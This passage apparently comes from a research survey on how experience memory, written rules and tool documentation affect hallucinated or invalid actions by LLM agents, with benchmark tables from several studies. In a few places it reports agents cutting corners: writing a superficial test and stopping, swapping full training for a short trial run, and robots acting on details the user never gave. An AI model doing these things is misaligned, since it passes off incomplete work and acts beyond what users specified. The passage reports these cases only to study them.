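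These agents were reading their own files from earlier in the same game, not runs retrieved from other tasks, but the same repair could apply to a stored kitchen run. Replacing "go to countertop 2" with "go to the place where you saw the apple" would avoid tying the record to one location.

### Similar words, opposite goals

A similarity search can also retrieve a run with the opposite goal, because the two instructions may be worded almost alike, as in "heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies."

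*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case from ScienceWorld's "find-living" tasks, where the agent has to find a living thing. Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory, retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and followed it step by step. It scored -100 with the Flash version of DeepSeek-V4 and -80 with the Pro version, while an agent without memory solved the task. ScienceWorld penalizes some wrong actions, so following the wrong procedure can be much worse than doing nothing.

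A plan that pursues the opposite of the instruction contradicts the task, so it is hallucinated even if every object exists and every command is valid. Find-living is therefore a better example than MATE of a true memory producing a hallucinated plan. But Zhu and colleagues do not print the retrieved procedure, so readers cannot check exactly what the agent copied.

Their own system, STRATA, tries to prevent such mix-ups in two ways. Its retrieval score includes tags for the operation and the object, as well as the similarity of the text:

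$$s = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,g + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,\ell$$

Here $c$ is the new task's similarity to the stored procedure, and $g$ is its similarity to the stored description of when the procedure applies. $\ell$ measures shared words, and $J$ is the number of tags the two share divided by the number of distinct tags across both.

Suppose the new task is to cool tin, and all three text similarities are 0.9 for both a cooling procedure and a heating procedure. The text terms add up to 0.63 for each. The cooling procedure matches both tags, so $J$ is 1 and the score is 0.93. The heating procedure shares only "tin" out of "tin", "heat" and "cool", so $J$ is one third and the score is 0.73. The right procedure ranks higher, but the wrong one is still well above STRATA's minimum score of 0.35.

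STRATA therefore also adds contrast links between stored procedures with opposite operations. When it retrieves one, it includes the other with a warning not to confuse them. The next table gives the average score on ScienceWorld and the success rate on ALFWorld, both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 |
| STRATA without contrast links | 78.7 | 89.5 |
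| STRATA with links added by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| STRATA with links added by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 |

Without the links, STRATA did slightly worse in ScienceWorld than an agent with no memory. Adding them raised its score by 18 points. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks with few opposite operations, they added only 1.8 points. This supports the explanation that the links prevent mix-ups, since a generally helpful warning should have helped more with web browsing.

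The ScienceWorld gain is uncertain because the test had only 23 tasks. Changing one task's score from -100 to 100 would raise the average by 8.7 points, so two such changes could account for nearly all of the gain. The ALFWorld gain of 9.1 points, or about 12 of 134 tasks, is harder to dismiss.

It is also unclear whether the links repaired the find-living case. Zhu and colleagues did not add them to Hermes. Their rule relies on a hand-written list of two pairs of opposites (heat/cool and create/delete), and neither pair obviously applies to finding a living thing. A link must also connect two stored procedures, so an agent whose memory holds only the wrong one gets no warning. In three trap tasks, STRATA supplied the warning and the right procedure every time, but the agent still had to act on them.

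The warnings may also lower performance on some tasks. On ALFWorld's heating tasks, STRATA scored 96.7 percent, slightly below two other memory systems at 97.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the warnings make the agent too cautious. They have no explanation for STRATA's score of 93.6 percent on cleaning tasks, which was lower than every other memory system's.

A correction that fixes one task can break another that differs by a single condition. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged "at least 18". If an agent writes "age > 18", the query leaves out 18-year-olds, and changing ">" to "≥" fixes it. The same change would wrongly include 18-year-olds in a query for people "strictly above 18". On look-alike tasks such as these, the paper's system used memories harmfully in 11.8 percent of cases. Deleting the stored conditions that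 specify when each correction applies, while leaving the corrections unchanged, raised the rate to 34.2 percent.

Memory can make an agent both more successful and more easily misled. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes a shortcut in ALFWorld in which an agent goes to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one. This works for heating tasks, which tend to retrieve runs with microwaves, but the mention itself is not a reason to go there. With Qwen3.6-27B, a memory system called A-Mem raised accuracy on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 51.9 to 76.3 percent. On tasks designed to trigger this kind of shortcut, it raised the rate of misled reasoning from 10.6 to 39.5 percent, a problem that accuracy on the ordinary tasks did not reveal. Some increase is unsurprising, since an agent without memory has no retrieved text to mislead it.

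### Three ways to mislead a coding agent

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested what happens when coding agents use memories from other kinds of programming work. They ran agents on six benchmarks and turned the runs into memories. For each benchmark, the agent could retrieve three memories, but only from the other five. The researchers then examined tasks that the agent completed without memory and failed with it. They identified three main causes:

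- **A misleading resemblance.** A memory looks relevant but comes from a problem with a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions. The paper calls this "domain-mismatched anchoring".
- **False confidence in a check.** A memory about testing leads the agent to write a superficial test, pass it and stop, without meeting the actual requirements.
- **A good practice in the wrong place.** The agent follows a familiar procedure even though the new task calls for something else.

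In one case, a C++ exercise came with files for the agent to complete. The agent retrieved a workflow that had created a single new file in R. The agent copied the method of writing whole files and replaced the existing C++ files without checking their structure.

Another agent had to improve a program that learns to navigate a maze. It retrieved advice to check that all the necessary files exist before starting a long experiment. The agent used this advice to justify replacing full training with a short trial run, and it failed the task. The advice was sound, but a short trial can't show whether the program navigates well. Relying on such a weak test was poor judgment rather than hallucination, though the agent would have hallucinated about its own history if it had claimed, based on that trial, to have met the requirements.

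The next table gives GPT-5-mini's results with no memory, with full trajectories, and with "insights", which are short general lessons. "Within three" is the percentage of tasks the agent solved at least once in three attempts, and "per attempt" is its average success rate on a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Within three: none | Trajectories | Insights | Per attempt: none | Trajectories | Insights |
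|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 91.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 87.7 |
| Aider Polyglot | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| ReplicationBench | 11.1 | 12.2 | 18.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| MLGym-Bench | 66.7 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 52.8 | 63.9 |

Trajectories helped on some benchmarks but lowered both measures on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and on MLGym-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. Insights did not lower either measure on any benchmark. Kim and colleagues conclude that general lessons transfer better because they contain fewer details that do not fit the new task. The MLGym-Bench results are fragile, however, because the percentages are consistent with only 12 tasks, in which case the fall from 66.7 to 58.3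 percent is a difference of one task.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, trajectories helped the agent solve more tasks at least once in three attempts but slightly lowered its success rate per attempt. The paper does not report how many tasks the trajectories harmed or rescued, so even a benchmark with a net gain may include many harmed tasks. It also does not report how common each of the three causes was.

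Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied skills, which are reusable written instructions rather than records of past runs. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none, and confirmed 125 failures that they attribute to a skill. Only 38 of these meet the strict test of negative transfer, in which the agent completes the same task without a skill. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and succeeded with another.

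Few of the 125 failures came from obviously irrelevant skills. In 86, a skill that seemed relevant led the agent to omit a task requirement or implement it incorrectly. In another 24, the agent put its output in the wrong place, and 13 involved a mismatch with the software environment.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but a skill made the work much slower or more expensive. In 67 of these, the skill's advice led to excessive checking, the opposite of the problem in the maze example.

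## Retrieving rules and tool descriptions, and checking actions against them

A stored run shows that a command worked once in one kitchen, whereas a rule states the conditions the command requires. For example, an agent must be at the microwave and holding an object to heat it. A tool description does the same for software by listing the available functions and the inputs they accept. An agent can retrieve rules and tool descriptions as it retrieves past runs, and a program can check a proposed action against them before the agent executes it.

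### An agent with a memory and a rulebook

In *RPMS*, Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026) describe an ALFWorld agent that uses both past runs and written rules. Suppose it must put a hot mug in a cabinet and has just picked up mug 1. It chooses its next command in six steps:

1. A program reads the simulator's last reply and updates a record of where the agent is, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. The program looks for fixed patterns in the text, so this step does not use a language model.
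2. RPMS adds rules to the prompt. Some apply to every task, such as searching open surfaces before closed containers. Others give the usual order of steps for a heating task, or the conditions and effects of a command.
3. It retrieves memories of tasks with the same type and a similar object and destination.
4. It drops any memory whose hand state does not match the agent's.
5. It removes memories whose advice breaks a rule. One example is a memory that recommends putting an apple in the fridge to cool it. In ALFWorld, "cool" is a single command, and the apple stays in the agent's hand. If a memory only might conflict with a rule, RPMS keeps it and adds a warning.
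6. The language model reads the rules, the remaining memories, the tracked state and the history, and writes a command.

The test in step 4 is simple. A memory passes only if

$$h_m = \varnothing \iff h_t = \varnothing$$

where $h_m$ is what the agent was holding when it stored the memory, $h_t$ is what it is holding now, and $\varnothing$ is an empty hand.

One memory that Yuan and colleagues show comes from the same task the agent now faces, which is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In the memory, the agent opens a fridge, goes to countertop 1, takes mug 2, goes to the microwave, opens it and heats the mug. RPMS recorded this sequence as starting with an empty hand, but the agent is now holding mug 1, so RPMS rejects the memory. Without the filter, the agent might have gone to the countertop and tried to take a second mug, which ALFWorld does not allow.

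The rejected memory also contained the steps the agent needed next, going to the microwave and heating the mug. If the agent's hand had been empty, the memory would have passed, even in a kitchen with no mug on countertop 1. The filter therefore prevents some skipped or repeated steps but does not check whether the objects in a memory exist in the current room.

RPMS also does not check the command that the language model finally writes. In one printed run, the agent has to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. It has no matching memories, but its prompt includes the rules, one of which is to verify preconditions before every action. Its first command is "open fridge 1", although it has not walked to the fridge, and the simulator replies "Nothing happens". The agent decides that the fridge must already be open and tries to take "apple 1" from it, though it has not yet seen any apple. When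 that fails too, it concludes that the fridge contains no apple, without having looked inside. It then finds apple 1 on a countertop and completes the task in ten steps, so the run counts as a success.

### Rules alone, memory alone, and both

Yuan and colleagues tested the rules and the memory separately and together on the 134 ALFWorld test tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B and one attempt per task. The no-memory baseline was ReAct with a list of commands and one fixed demonstration, which the other versions also had. The table gives success rates in percent, overall and for three of the six task types. "Look" tasks require examining an object under a lamp.

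| Added to the prompt | All tasks (134) | Place (24) | Look (18) | Cool (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 42.9 |
| Memory only | 41.0 | 70.8 | 11.1 | 52.4 |
| Rules only | 50.7 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Both, with conflict handling | 59.7 | 79.2 | 66.7 | 47.6 |

Rules raised the overall success rate by about 15 points and memory by about 5. When the agent had both but skipped step 5, it completed 47.8 percent of tasks, fewer than with rules alone. Removing the memories that broke a rule raised this to 55.2 percent, and also adding warnings raised it to 59.7 percent.

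Memory more than doubled success on place tasks, but rules did slightly better. The two may have supplied much the same information. The memory came from an agent that had the rules in its prompt while it practiced on 140 other tasks. Of the 233 entries, 157 are lessons from failed actions, each with a corrective rule, so the memory-only agent had some rules too.

On look tasks, memory alone cut successes from ten to two. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to unfiltered memories. But their appendix reports that switching off the hand filter lowered the memory-only agent's overall success by a further 3.7 points, so the filter must have been on in the main test and failed to remove whatever misled the agent on look tasks. Rules alone also lowered success on these tasks, to six, and the paper does not explain why combining rules and memory did better than either one alone or the plain baseline.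 With only 18 look tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The evidence that rules help is stronger than the evidence that adding memory to them helps. The agent completed 36 tasks with rules that it failed without them, and 16 the other way round, a split that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). The paper reports no significance test for the full system, because the researchers had task-by-task results only for a version that used warnings but removed no memories. That version completed 28 tasks that rules alone failed, and failed 25 that rules alone completed. The full system completed 12 more tasks than rules alone, which is promising but uncertain.

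In ScienceWorld, GPT-4 scored an average of 44.9 out of 100 without rules or memory, 46.0 with memory alone, 51.3 with rules alone and 54.0 with both. The researchers also ran the full system in ALFWorld with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved from 86.6 to 98.5 percent. They did not test rules and memory separately with that model, so the rules could account for the whole gain.

The main drawback of this approach is that people had to write the rules. For ScienceWorld, the researchers had to rewrite the rules about tasks and commands and design a new way to sort tasks into types. Mistakes in the rules also spread, because RPMS gives rules priority over memories and would delete a correct memory that contradicted a wrong rule. The comparison with ReAct partly measures the benefit of being given information that the ReAct agent has to discover. For example, the RPMS agent can read that heating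 an object does not involve putting it in the microwave, which few people would guess.

Yuan and colleagues don't report how often hallucinations or invalid actions occurred, so their results don't show whether the rules mainly corrected false beliefs like this one or prevented skipped steps.

### Remembering which actions failed

In *RAG-Modulo*, Jain, Jermaine and Unhelkar (2024) counted actions that could not be executed. Their agent stores single decisions instead of whole runs. Each entry contains the goal, the previous action, feedback on whether that action was feasible, the current observation, and the action the agent took next. At every step, the agent retrieves the entries most similar to its current situation.

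The feedback comes from three programs that the paper calls critics. One checks the wording of an action. Another checks whether the action makes sense given what the agent can see, for example whether it has the right key for a door. The third tries to carry out the action and reports any obstacle. Unlike JARVIS-1's self-check, in which the model that wrote the plan also evaluates it, these critics do not share the planner's errors about the environment.

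The agent stores only feasible actions from completed tasks, but an entry can include the failed action just before the feasible one. In one example, the agent has to put down a blue key before it can pick up a green one. It retrieves a past decision in which an agent failed to drop an object because the space was occupied, then moves to an empty space before dropping the key. A memory that kept only successful commands would contain the move but not the reason for it.

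The team tested the agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with keys, balls and doors. Each task in the Synth level gives one instruction, while BossLevel tasks combine several. The table compares the agent with and without the memory, and both versions have the critics. The last column shows the average number of infeasible actions divided by the average run length.

| Level | Memory | Tasks completed | Infeasible actions per task | Actions per task | Infeasible share |
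|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | No | 43% | 6.72 | 16.23 | 41% |
| Synth | Yes | 48% | 5.18 | 14.82 | 35% |
| BossLevel | No | 37% | 6.07 | 14.48 | 42% |
| BossLevel | Yes | 57% | 3.74 | 12.48 | 30% |

On BossLevel, memory cut the number of infeasible actions by 38 percent but shortened runs by only 14 percent, so shorter runs explain only part of the improvement. The drop in infeasible actions on Synth is smaller, and the error ranges overlap.

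This count is closer to a hallucination rate than the success rate is, but it still mixes different kinds of error. Jain and colleagues report only the total, without a breakdown of the critics' feedback that would show which kinds the memory prevented. They also do not specify whether the version without memory kept any fixed examples.

Success peaked at five retrieved entries on BossLevel and ten on Synth. With more entries, infeasible actions became more common again. The researchers suggest that the extra entries were less relevant and distracted the model.

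### Documentation and invented functions

Many agents act by calling software functions instead of moving around a room. Each function has an exact name and accepts certain inputs, called parameters, and the set of functions that a piece of software offers is its API. Researchers can detect a call to a nonexistent function by checking it against the list of real ones, so they can count invented actions much more directly in tool use than in household tasks.

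In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three online libraries, then asked language models to write the right call for requests such as turning recorded speech into text. They counted a call as hallucinated if it matched nothing in the collection, and as an ordinary error if it loaded a real but unsuitable model.

The researchers then added one retrieved document to the prompt. They retrieved it with either BM25, a standard method that searches by matching words, or GPT-Index, which uses an OpenAI model to search. In a final condition, the model always received the correct document. These are GPT-4's results, in percent, on TorchHub, the smallest of the three libraries.

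| Document in the prompt | Correct call | Invented call | Real but wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.70 | 36.55 | 24.70 |
| Found by BM25 | 35.48 | 11.29 | 53.22 |
| Found by GPT-Index | 59.13 | 1.07 | 39.78 |
| The correct one | 66.12 | 0.53 | 33.33 |

Retrieval with BM25 cut GPT-4's invented calls by more than two-thirds, but its wrong calls more than doubled and it got slightly fewer requests right. This is probably because BM25 often retrieved the wrong document and GPT-4 copied the call from it. The success rate alone would not have shown the drop in hallucination. With GPT-Index, GPT-4 invented fewer calls and also got more requests right.

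Giving a model the correct document did not always eliminate hallucinations. On TensorFlow Hub, it reduced the hallucination rate from 78.65 to 37.95 percent for GPT-4 and from 47.88 to 0.29 percent for GPT-3.5, an older model.

Retrieval increased hallucination in one version of Gorilla, a Llama model that the team trained to write these calls. That version was trained without documents. On requests for models from Hugging Face, it invented 10.95 percent of its calls when given no document and 46.46 percent when given one retrieved by BM25. Another version, trained with the correct document in each prompt, invented 6.42 percent with BM25 but 99.67 percent with no document. ExpRAG-LoRA showed a milder form of the same dependence in ScienceWorld.

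A later benchmark of calls to cloud services suggests that documentation helps most with functions a model rarely saw in training. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, found that it raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls to rare functions from 38.58 to 47.94 percent. For common functions, a weak retriever lowered performance by 39 points. They therefore proposed retrieving a document only when the model's call was missing from an index of real functions or the model had low confidence in the call. This raised GPT-4o's overall share of valid calls by 8.2 points.

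### Documents against what the model already knows

More recent experiments test what happens when a document contradicts the model's training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 functions that Python libraries had added, changed or replaced after most of the tested models finished training. Eleven models had to write code that used each function. In one condition, the prompt contained a short description of the change. In the other, it also contained the full documentation.

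The share of code that ran rose from 42.55 percent when the prompt only described the change to 66.36 percent when it also included the documentation. The remaining failures included outdated calls, invented functions and incorrect parameters. Asking the models to review their own code against the documentation also helped, and the two reasoning methods the researchers tried raised the share that ran by about 11 points.

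*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include a condition with no documentation. The study used libraries that the models were unlikely to know well and supplied the correct documents, so search errors could not affect the result. On tasks for one of the libraries, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 12.19 percent without documentation and 44.79 percent with it, and the larger GLM-4-Plus improved from 34.91 to 56.21 percent. For another library, the gains were between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points. Many of those tasks had strong hints in their wording and starter code, so the larger models could solve some from general programming knowledge.

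A model can invent a function even when its prompt contains accurate documentation. In one failure, the task was to smooth a series of numbers by averaging each one with its neighbors. The prompt described the library's array type and its "maximum" function, which the task needed, but did not list functions that were missing from the library. The model called "ndx.average", which does not exist. It probably took the name from NumPy, a popular library that does have an "average" function.

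Past experience can supply such warnings. MEMCODER, built by Li and colleagues, runs the code it writes and stores what it learns about single functions, pairs of functions and whole tasks. It keeps working examples, advice based on errors, and a list of function names that it invented. If a name keeps causing failures, or has appeared alongside one of the functions in the current task, the prompt warns against using it. Adding this memory to ordinary document retrieval raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 18.4 percentage points. Because this figure measures task success, it does not show how much the warnings about invented names contributed.

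Here, adding experience to a statement of what is allowed helped a lot, whereas in RPMS most of the gain came from the rules. This may be because the RPMS rules already explain how to combine commands into a procedure, while software documentation often describes each function separately. Worked examples may be the most useful part of documentation for the same reason. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chen and others with 1,017 functions from less common Python libraries. Removing the code examples from the documentation reduced accuracy from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39.

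A model can also ignore a tool description it has been given. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave models a list of tools that always included a suitable one, then replaced that tool with an equivalent under a different name. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the model chose a wrong or unavailable tool, which includes wrong choices among real tools as well as invented ones.

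| Model | Original name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gorilla training | 13.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 19.4 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Gorilla training | 9.1 | 53.7 |

To find out why, the researchers removed the tool list and asked each model ten times which tool it would call. On average, the six models gave their most common answer 61 to 78 percent of the time. The stronger this preference, the more often the model chose wrongly when the list contained a different name. Training the models with documents, as Gorilla does, made them better with the original names and worse with the new ones.

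The old name here comes from the model's training, unlike the outdated commands in the MATE experiment, so deleting memories would not help. Calling a tool by a name that is not on the current list is a hallucination under the narrower definition. Qi and colleagues reduced these errors by detecting the conflict inside the model and strengthening its attention to the tool names and descriptions. The error rate fell by an average of 23.7 points across six ways of presenting the tools.

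### Checking a call before it runs

A separate program can stop a bad tool call, whereas a prompt can only influence what the model writes. The simplest such program checks that the tool's name is in the list of available tools and that the inputs match those declared for the tool.

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, measured how often such a check is needed. Ten models each received 60 prompts, all written to provoke hallucinated calls, in two conditions. In one, the prompt described the tools and the model wrote its call as ordinary text. In the other, the model used an interface that pushes its output to fit the list of declared tools and inputs. The models invented 34 tools when writing ordinary text and three when using the stricter interface.

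The prompts were adversarial, so these counts do not show how often models invent tools in everyday use. It is also harder to judge how much the stricter interface reduces other errors, because some models often declined to make a call. Claude Opus 4.8 made no hallucinated calls through that interface, but it made no call on 70 percent of the prompts. When it wrote its calls as ordinary text, it hallucinated on 13 percent, always by giving an input of the wrong type, such as words where the tool expects a number.

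Checking calls against the list of available tools rejects every invented tool by definition, but it cannot reject a valid call that is wrong. Iyer scripted 400 calls that combined one tool's name with another tool's inputs, and 61 passed because the two tools accepted similar inputs. The check would also miss the error in MIRAGE-Bench where an agent typed Mark's message into Mike's chat.

Invented input values, or hallucinated parameters, can be a more serious problem than hallucinated tool choices. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that in most cases hallucinated parameters lowered agents' task success by more than 12 percent, compared with less than 8 percent for hallucinated tool choices. Agents often noticed that they had chosen the wrong tool and tried another, but after using a wrong parameter they tended to trust the result.

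A stronger check compares the call with the current state of the environment. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a checker for coding agents that works out what a proposed command assumes and tests each assumption. If the agent is about to run code that imports "env" from a module, StateMirror reads the module to check that the name exists. In the paper's example, the module contains only "Env", with a capital letter, so StateMirror reports the mismatch before the code runs, and the agent can correct it.

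The researchers first examined 4,398 runs of an agent that repairs software and confirmed 9,595 calls that relied on a false assumption, or about 8 percent of all calls. At least one such call occurred in 46.6 percent of failed runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones. Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43 percent of these calls, and missing Python modules or functions for 42 percent.

Shan and colleagues call all of these hallucinations. Their definition is wider than Zhang and colleagues' because it includes reasonable guesses about files the agent has not yet looked for. Their measure is closer to an invalid-action rate, although human annotators confirmed each case.

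In a test on 2,508 labeled actions, 94 percent of StateMirror's warnings were correct. Its combined accuracy score implies that it caught about 72 percent of the bad calls. Agents that received warnings fixed at least 95 percent of the flagged calls. The check takes about 1.5 milliseconds and needs no language model.

The researchers then ran the agent with StateMirror on 79 tasks where these errors had occurred. The agent took 15.8 percent less time and used 11.8 percent fewer tokens, but solved about as many tasks as before. Reducing bad calls didn't help it solve more tasks, perhaps because Python's error messages already helped it recover. The same kind of check might help more in ALFWorld, where the agent gets no reason for a failure.

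StateMirror needs no store of past runs, and its checks stay up to date because it reads the current files. The specific warnings in HEAL also required a record of what exists. The file system provides this record for software, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no equivalent.

### Remembering when to ask

A list of rules can't settle what a user meant. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal, a plastic and a ceramic bowl on the counter, all three are real objects and the robot could carry out the instruction with any of them. If it picks the plastic bowl and acts as though the user had asked for that one, it has added a detail the user didn't give.

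Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) built a memory for such cases in *Introspective Planning*. It stores explanations of why certain options were right instead of records of what a robot did. For each of 400 practice tasks, a language model lists several possible actions, people supply the correct ones, and the model then explains why they are correct. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar tasks and their explanations. The model lists the options for the new task, reasons about them in the same way, and either acts or asks the user to choose.

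The researchers tested two ways of making that decision. In direct prediction, the model simply names the options it considers valid. Conformal prediction uses the model's confidence in each option and provides a statistical guarantee. On a set of practice tasks with known answers, the system calculates a score for each task:

$$s_i = 1 - f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the option the user wanted, and $f(z_i)$ is the model's confidence in it. A high score means the model had little confidence in the right option. The system then finds a threshold $\hat{q}$ high enough to cover the desired share of these scores, such as 85 percent. For a new task, it keeps every option whose confidence is at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If the new tasks resemble the practice tasks, the kept options will include the one the user wanted about 85 percent of the time or more.

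Suppose $\hat{q}$ is 0.85 and a user asks for "that soda". If the model's confidence is 0.5 for a Coke, 0.4 for a Sprite and 0.1 for an apple, the robot keeps both sodas as options and asks which one the user wants. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, it keeps only the Coke and fetches it.

A robot that asks about everything will usually include the right option, so success rates do not capture its judgment. Liang and colleagues therefore measured how often the robot asked when the instruction was clear (over-asking), how often it was wrong when it did not ask (overstepping), and how often it was certain about an unsafe action. The table gives these rates in percent for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that emphasize safety. KnowNo, an earlier method, uses conformal prediction without retrieved explanations.

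| Method | Over-asks | Oversteps | Unsafe | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples, direct prediction | 3.8 | 36.2 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| Retrieved explanations without human answers | 2.6 | 26.1 | 4.0 | 88.0 |
| Introspective planning, direct prediction | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 96.5 |
| KnowNo | 51.3 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 84.5 |
| Introspective planning, conformal prediction | 6.4 | 21.6 | 1.5 | 87.5 |

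Retrieval alone brought a modest improvement. When the model wrote its stored explanations without knowing the right answers, the robot still overstepped in 26.1 percent of the cases where it was certain. With explanations based on human answers, the rate was 3.8 percent. Liang and colleagues found that many of the explanations written without those answers were misleading. The quality of the entries therefore seems to have mattered more than retrieving them, although the two methods also use different prompts. The 3.8 percent figure represents only two or three mistakes, since the robot asked for help on about two-thirds of the tasks.

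Overstepping only partly overlaps with hallucinating. A robot that misjudges which bowl is safe may just be mistaken about the properties of plastic. But the measure also includes cases where the robot acts on a detail the user never gave, and neither a count of invalid actions nor a check against a list of tools would detect those cases.

An ordinary experience memory might even make such mistakes more likely, because it contains completed tasks, in which the agent found an object and used it, and few if any examples of the agent stopping to ask. For example, a record of a successful wash would not show a model that it should tell the user when there is no washing machine. The introspective memory does contain examples of uncertainty, but people have to label the right options. Liang and colleagues report that about 100 labeled tasks were enough for satisfactory results.

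## How a growing memory spreads or sheds errors

Unlike the memory in introspective planning, most experience memories contain no answers checked by people, because the agent fills them with its own runs.

In the run described earlier, RAP's agent planned to use cabinets 1 to 6 in a kitchen with only four, but still put the cloth away successfully. RAP stores the agent's thoughts, so the false count would go into the memory. If the agent next had to put a clean plate in a cabinet in a kitchen with three, it might retrieve the cloth run, copy the plan to try cabinets 1 to 6, find room in cabinet 2 and succeed. The memory would then hold two runs with the same mistake, and an agent that retrieved both would see two examples that agree.

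How far a bad record spreads depends on how closely agents imitate what they retrieve and on which runs the system keeps.

### Four rules for adding records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this cycle with three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records. Another predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds. The third identifies the type of attack, if any, from features of network traffic. The agents worked through 2,392, 2,000 and 1,200 tasks respectively, starting with 100 to 180 example records.

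The researchers compared four rules for what the system stores after each task: nothing, every run, only the runs that a language model approved, or only the runs whose output matched the known correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing (fixed memory) | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
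| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Store what a model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Store what matches the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for the health-records and driving agents. The intrusion agent was much less sensitive to the rule, and its first three results were within eight tasks of each other.

The driving agent gives the clearest evidence that the quality of the records matters. It ended up with almost as many records under the model judge (1,161) as under the known-answer check (1,178), but its success rate was 14 points lower with the judge. It even did worse with the judge than with its fixed memory of correct examples. The judge's instructions allow any path that heads roughly toward the goal, stays on drivable ground and avoids collisions, so the judge could approve a path well away from the one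 that the test counts as correct.

In the health-records test, the "judge" is only the agent's own signal that it has finished. Storing the runs that the agent marked as finished added 1,781 records, but it answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the added records must have been wrong. Accuracy still nearly doubled compared with the fixed memory. Perhaps finished runs with wrong answers still contain working code for querying the database, whereas storing everything also keeps unfinished runs, which may lack such code.

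The known-answer check is meant to simulate a person who reviews each run, but a deployed agent often has no such reviewer. For example, a doctor who asks how many patients received a drug does not already know the number. The 38.86 and 50.94 percent figures show what a memory can achieve with near-perfect feedback. An agent that must judge its own work may perform closer to the row above.

These figures all measure accuracy, so the study shows how errors in general spread, rather than hallucinations in particular. A badly predicted path is not a hallucination, and faulty database code may or may not contain one.

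### How closely agents imitate

Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old one. They call this the experience-following property. For the health-records agent, they measured how similar the questions were using text vectors, and how similar the answers were using a tool that detects copied code. The pattern held for all three agents, and it also held for the driving agent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

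This correlation alone does not show that agents copy, because similar tasks should have similar answers anyway. The driving measurement is also unclear, because the appendix describes output similarity as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of imitation.

A second experiment avoids this problem. For each driving task, the researchers replaced the agent's stored path in the retrieved record with the correct path. The task and the choice of record stayed the same, so any difference had to come from errors in the stored outputs. The agent did better with the corrected records from the start. The gap widened over more tasks under the store-everything and model-judge rules, as expected if errors were passing from record to record, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation.

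The gap may also widen because a larger memory is more likely to contain a close match for each task, and the agent imitates close matches more faithfully. Each wrong record would then do more damage even if the share of wrong records stayed the same.

With the known-answer check, the gap shrank instead. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones. The paths that pass this check are only approximately right, so a memory can contain errors and still be useful.

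The researchers also added random noise to the driving agent's starting records and did not let it add new ones. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. This shows the harm from imitating bad records when errors cannot spread to new ones.

### Rules for deleting records

A system that cannot keep every error out can try to remove errors later. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period, and another that deletes records with a poor history. The history rule applies once the agent has retrieved a record a minimum number of times, and deletes it if

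$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} u_m \le \beta$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, $u_m$ is the score on the $m$-th task for which it did so, and $\beta$ is a threshold. With the known-answer check, the threshold for health records was 0.7. If the agent retrieved a record for six questions and got four right, the average would be 0.67 and the system would delete the record.

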